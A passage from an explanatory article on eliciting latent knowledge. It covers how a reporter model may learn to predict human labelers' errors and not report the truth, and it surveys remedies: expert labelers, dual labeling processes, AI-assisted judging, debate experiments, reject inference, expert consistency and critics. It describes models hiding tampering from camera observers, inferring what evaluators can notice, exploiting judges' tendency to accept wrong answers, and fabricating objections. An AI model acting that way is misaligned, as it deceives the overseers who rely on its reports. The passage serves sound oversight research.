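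These were all yes/no tasks, and the correct labels came from an answer key, so they were equally easy to get for every question. The students probably also knew much of the material from pretraining. In the 1,000-question example, 160 of the 188 errors are among the 400 questions at levels 4 and 5. Correct labels for those questions would remove most of the damage from forced guessing, but the developer would need someone who can answer them.

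## Getting better labels for hard examples

Correct labels for hard questions have to come from a person or system that can answer questions the labeler can't. That source will have limits too, and a model can learn to predict its labels, including its mistakes, just as it can with the original labeler.

### Asking someone who knows more

For the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the building, try to fool the people watching its cameras, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could find 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator's label is correct, so a model that predicts the observer's conclusion gets this example wrong.

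But it doesn't count against a model that predicts a more thorough person's labels. Such a model could check for all 100 flaws and match the operator's labels about as well as a truth-reporting model does, but it would still miss the transistor attack, which no human could recognize.

The 1,000-question example shows how much a better-informed labeler might help. Suppose a second labeler answers every question and gets 89 wrong, all among the 188 that the first labeler would get wrong. The second labeler's answers correct the other 99. With these labels, and at 6.6 bits per predictable error, the truth-reporting model scores better than a model that predicts the first labeler on 99 questions and worse on 89, for a net lead of about 66 bits. It scores no better on any question than a model that predicts the second labeler, and it trails that model by about 590 bits because of the 89 remaining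 errors.

Labelers can also use hindsight. A patient's later records may show that a supposed collapsed lung was a skin fold. But hindsight helps only if the evidence survived. In Christiano's example, a person counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden behind something else. People who study the video afterwards may also miss it and confirm the wrong count.

Extra cameras and sensors would record more evidence. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might fool them all. They also consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

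AI assistants could instead teach people about transistors and whatever else they don't understand. The objection in the 2021 report is that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one to explain it. A future system might predict how proteins fold long before developers have enough computation to train an assistant that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A model could then learn to predict the answers of the best-taught person the developers can afford, and fail wherever the predictor's knowledge exceeds that person's.

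Christiano and colleagues recommend that developers who have to act now train several reporters on labels from different people, who might make different mistakes, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter detects tampering. A reporter that imitates people would usually miss the tampering that people miss, so even one report of tampering deserves attention. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for reporting tampering or for differing from the others. Christiano and colleagues would also keep some of the reporters' training data away from the predictor, so that it can't reliably infer what the evaluators can notice.

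### A simple labeling process and a complex one

Christiano has also proposed using two labeling processes together. In the simple process, a person who was present answers a question about what happened. The complex process draws on camera footage, several people's answers, computer records and AI assistance to work out the best answer it can. The developers then build two datasets:

- The small set contains questions on which they believe the simple process is right.
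- The large set contains the small set plus some questions on which the complex process caught a mistake by the simple one. These might be a tenth as numerous as the questions in the small set.

A model that predicts the simple process fits the small set but fails on the corrected mistakes. A model that reports the truth fits both sets, but so does a model that predicts the complex process.

To favor the truth-reporting model, Christiano combines the datasets with the two-output training procedure that Hubinger analyzed. The two outputs must agree on the small set, and the main output must also fit the large set. Christiano again uses invented lengths: 1,000 bits to predict the simple process, 2,000 to predict the complex one and 10,000 to report the truth. N is the length in bits of the model's knowledge of the world.

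| Main output | Second output | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the simple process | Any | Doesn't fit the large set |
| Reports the truth | Predicts the simple process | N + 11,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000 |
| Predicts the complex process | Predicts the complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts the complex process | Predicts the simple process | At least N + 2,000, minus whatever their agreement saves |

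The pair that includes the truth-reporting model is shortest if agreement between the two labeling processes saves less than 1,000 bits. It saves some, because knowing what counts as an error means knowing something about people. Christiano expects this to be small compared with everything a model needs to know about language, but he calls the assumptions as a whole "somewhat-heroic". If we simply preferred the shortest model, we would choose the one that predicts the complex process, which is 8,000 bits shorter than the truth-reporting one.

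When a developer adds corrections to discourage a model from imitating one labeler, the corrections also give the model partial information about where that labeler goes wrong. A training set with only correct labels on easy questions doesn't contain this information.

If the developers build the small set by keeping the questions on which the two processes agree, it will still contain the errors that both processes make. If the two processes were like the two labelers in the example above, they would agree on 901 questions and both be wrong on 89 of those, or about 10%. The developers would have to restrict the small set to easier questions, where shared errors are rarer.

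### Judging with AI help

A labeler might also judge hard answers better with help from an AI system, though the help can introduce bias. Recchia and colleagues gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also got suggestions from GPT-4 on how to research whether its answer was right.

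GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right on 74% without GPT-4's suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting all of its answers. They shifted less toward its wrong answers than toward its right ones. But even when GPT-4 was wrong, research made them more confident in its answer on average, and several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

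Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. If a person knows 40% of the answers and a model is right on 75% of the rest, the person scores 85% this way without catching any of the model's errors. The labels on hard questions are then the model's answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Recchia and colleagues say we can't conclude much from their results about more elaborate methods.

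One such method is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on claims about little-known technologies, with 507 human judgments across five experiments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Questioning a single AI adviser assigned to defend one answer left accuracy at about 50%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar difference for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61% to 60%.

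Debate helped people, but 42% of their judgments after debate in the first study were still wrong. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence or another measure, gave the highest accuracy, 65%. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Carro and colleagues report that in 14 of 20 test conditions, at least 70% of AI judges' errors were accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. A model in training could exploit this tendency. The researchers didn't train their debaters, but they cite one study in which training through debate reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

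### Tolerating a limited share of human errors

UK AISI designed a form of debate based on its assumption that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions. One debater, Alice, defends a statement, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a share ε of all questions as ones the human judge answers unreliably, and may replace the judge's answers to them with any others. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that holds whichever questions the judge gets wrong, up to that share.

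Suppose ε is 1%. If Alice's argument depends on one human judgment, Bob can mark that question and win. If it depends on the majority answer to a group of questions that make up 3% of the total, and the judge answers all of them in Alice's favor, Bob can overturn only a third of them, so her argument still holds.

Bob's rule would be too large to write out, so UK AISI suggests using a frozen copy of Bob that decides on each question separately. The debaters can sample questions to check that the copy doesn't reject too many.

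A commenter on the proposal worried that the questions relevant to any one topic may be a tiny fraction of all questions. Bob could then mark all the relevant questions and stay within the limit, which would leave Alice unable to prove even a true statement. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions.

One reply was that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers from larger, more expert teams with more time, and compare the ordinary judge's answers with those. This finds only the errors that the better team doesn't share. In the example with two labelers, it would find 99 errors in 1,000 questions, giving an estimated ε of about 10% when the true figure is 18.8%. The other reply was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. This measures how much error the method can tolerate,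 but not how often people are wrong.

This difficulty arises in other proposals too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proves guarantees for a person who checks an AI system's claims over several rounds. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and whoever applies them has to supply limits on both rates for each application.

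### Filling in labels by inference

A developer can also guess the missing labels from the existing ones. Lenders do this for applicants they rejected and call it *reject inference*. Most studies of it test their methods on accepted applicants, so they don't measure how well the methods work on rejected ones. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) had a better test, because a company that made small loans in Spain had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those the company accepted in the usual way.

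The next table shows how well models predicted repayment in the random group after different treatments of about 18,000 rejected applications. The last column gives the share of bad loans among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment | AUROC | Bad loans among safest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Label every rejected applicant as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
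| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them with a model trained on accepted applicants | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Give accepted applicants different weights | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only selected rejected applicants | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The best method first drops rejected applicants who are very unlike the accepted ones, because a model's predictions about them are unreliable. It also drops those who are very similar, because they add little. From the rest, it labels only those for whom a simple model makes its most extreme predictions. Most of the improvement came from dropping applicants at the start. The method therefore works partly by leaving the hardest cases, the applicants least like the accepted ones, unlabeled. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has only modest potential for improving models.

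Guessed labels were much more useful for evaluation. Estimates of a model's AUROC from accepted applicants alone were typically off by 0.12. Kozodoi and colleagues filled in the rejected applicants' outcomes at random many times, using probabilities from an earlier scoring model, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error to 0.01. A developer could estimate a model's accuracy on skipped questions in a similar way, but only with reasonable estimates of how likely each answer is to be right.

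Training on guessed labels can also pass on the labeler's mistakes. This will happen if the model that guesses the missing labels has learned to predict the labeler's answers.

Experts' decisions can also serve as labels for cases on which the experts consistently agree, as De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested in their paper on selective labels. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* for records in which only one expert has judged each case. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases it predicts with at least 95% confidence. They then test how each prediction would change if one expert's cases counted for slightly more, and drop from this set any case where the prediction depends on only a few experts. They label the remaining cases with the experts' decision and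 keep the recorded outcome for all others.

Agreement among experts can supply labels when there are no outcomes to weight. If workers at a child-abuse hotline never send an investigator for a certain kind of call, there are no outcomes for those calls, but the workers' unanimous decision may be good evidence that the risk is low. The workers may also all be making the same mistake, and their decisions alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

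De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated both possibilities with emergency-room data and 20 invented experts who decided which patients needed priority. A model trained on recorded outcomes alone had an AUROC of about 0.80. Adding the experts' decisions raised it to 0.86 when the experts were highly accurate on most patients and erred only on one group. When half of the experts wrongly denied priority to every woman, it was 0.82, because their disagreement with the others kept most of the bias out. When all of them did, it fell to 0.60. The method protects against a bias that only some experts hold, but copies one they all share. In the last case, an unusually large change in how often the model selected women signaled the problem, but such a change could also mean that the experts were correcting a bias in the recorded outcomes.

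### Penalizing only clear mistakes

Christiano and colleagues also suggest making training more forgiving. For each answer the model gives, the developers generate an alternative. The answer gets a loss of 1 if a person finds it unambiguously worse than the alternative, and a loss of 0 otherwise. An honest answer then gets a loss of 1 only when a person confidently prefers a worse alternative.

The developers could make such mistakes rarer by training an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. The critic may often leave the person too unsure to judge, which is fine as long as enough confident judgments remain. Christiano and colleagues think the critic's task is fairly easy for a system that can predict both what will happen and what people will believe. They acknowledge that a sophisticated enough critic could make a person doubt anything, and hope methods such as debate can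 prevent this.

Critics can also be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that they fabricated objections in 3% to 11% of cases on programming problems. Evidence is mixed on whether confidence is a good guide to which judgments to keep. Highly confident judgments after debate were more reliable in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, but Recchia's participants became more confident in wrong answers as they did more research.

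Even a good critic brings back the gap in hard examples, because withdrawing an answer leaves the question unlabeled, just as skipping it would. Suppose a critic reviews the 524 answers in the 1,000-question example and persuades the labeler to withdraw 80% of the wrong ones, along with 2%, 5%, 15%, 50% and 50% of the right ones at levels 1 to 5, respectively. About 470 answers remain. The error rate falls from 2.2% to 0.5%, but the share of answers at levels 4 and 5 also falls, from 6.5% to 3.3%.

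The more data the truth-reporting model needs, the lower the error rate has to be. Christiano and colleagues estimate that the whole training set must have less than one expected error, so a billion examples would require an error rate below 1 in a billion. If the model learned from fewer examples, the error rate could be higher. Letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor is one way to speed up learning, but it might also make it easier to learn to predict people.

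Very low label error rates are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 label in 10,000 is wrong, a developer would have to check about 30,000 random labels and find no errors. For 1 in a billion, they would have to check about 3 billion.

Developers may not have to take equal care with every label. If training favors the truth-reporting model except for a few bad labels, those labels should have an unusually large influence on how the model answers questions where truth and opinion differ. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding these labels by their influence, then removing them or relabeling them more carefully. But the corrections in Christiano's large set would also stand out, because a model that predicts the simple process would give them low probability. Relabeling is therefore safer than removal, which could delete the labels that favor the truth.

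### Comparing the remedies

The table also includes the remedies that use only existing labels or the labeler's own guesses.

| Remedy | Effect on the gap | Effect on label errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting existing labels | Rebalances kinds of example that have labels, leaves the others empty | Changes no labels, but errors on hard examples count for more | Noisier training and estimates |
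| Forbidding skips | Closes it | Adds the labeler's guesses | More of the labeler's time |
| Keeping only trusted guesses | Reopens most of it | Removes many errors, but fewer on the hardest examples | Known answers to train the filter |
| Better-informed labeler | Narrows it as far as that labeler's knowledge goes | Corrects some errors, keeps those the new labeler makes | Expert time, staged events or a long wait |
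| Simple and complex labeling | Narrows it where the complex process can answer | Corrects some errors, keeps shared ones | Two labeling processes and an unproven training method |
| Debate | Can narrow it if judges decide questions they would have skipped | Fewer errors by people, mixed results for AI judges | Computation and judging time |
| Labels inferred by a model | Fills the parts most like the existing data | Can spread the model's own errors | Little to produce, but testing them takes true outcomes |
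| Labels from expert agreement | Fills it where experts always decide alike | Copies shared bias | Little, if records of past decisions exist |
| Penalizing only clear mistakes, with critics | Widens it | Removes errors that a critic can expose | A critic, and more examples for the same number of judgments |
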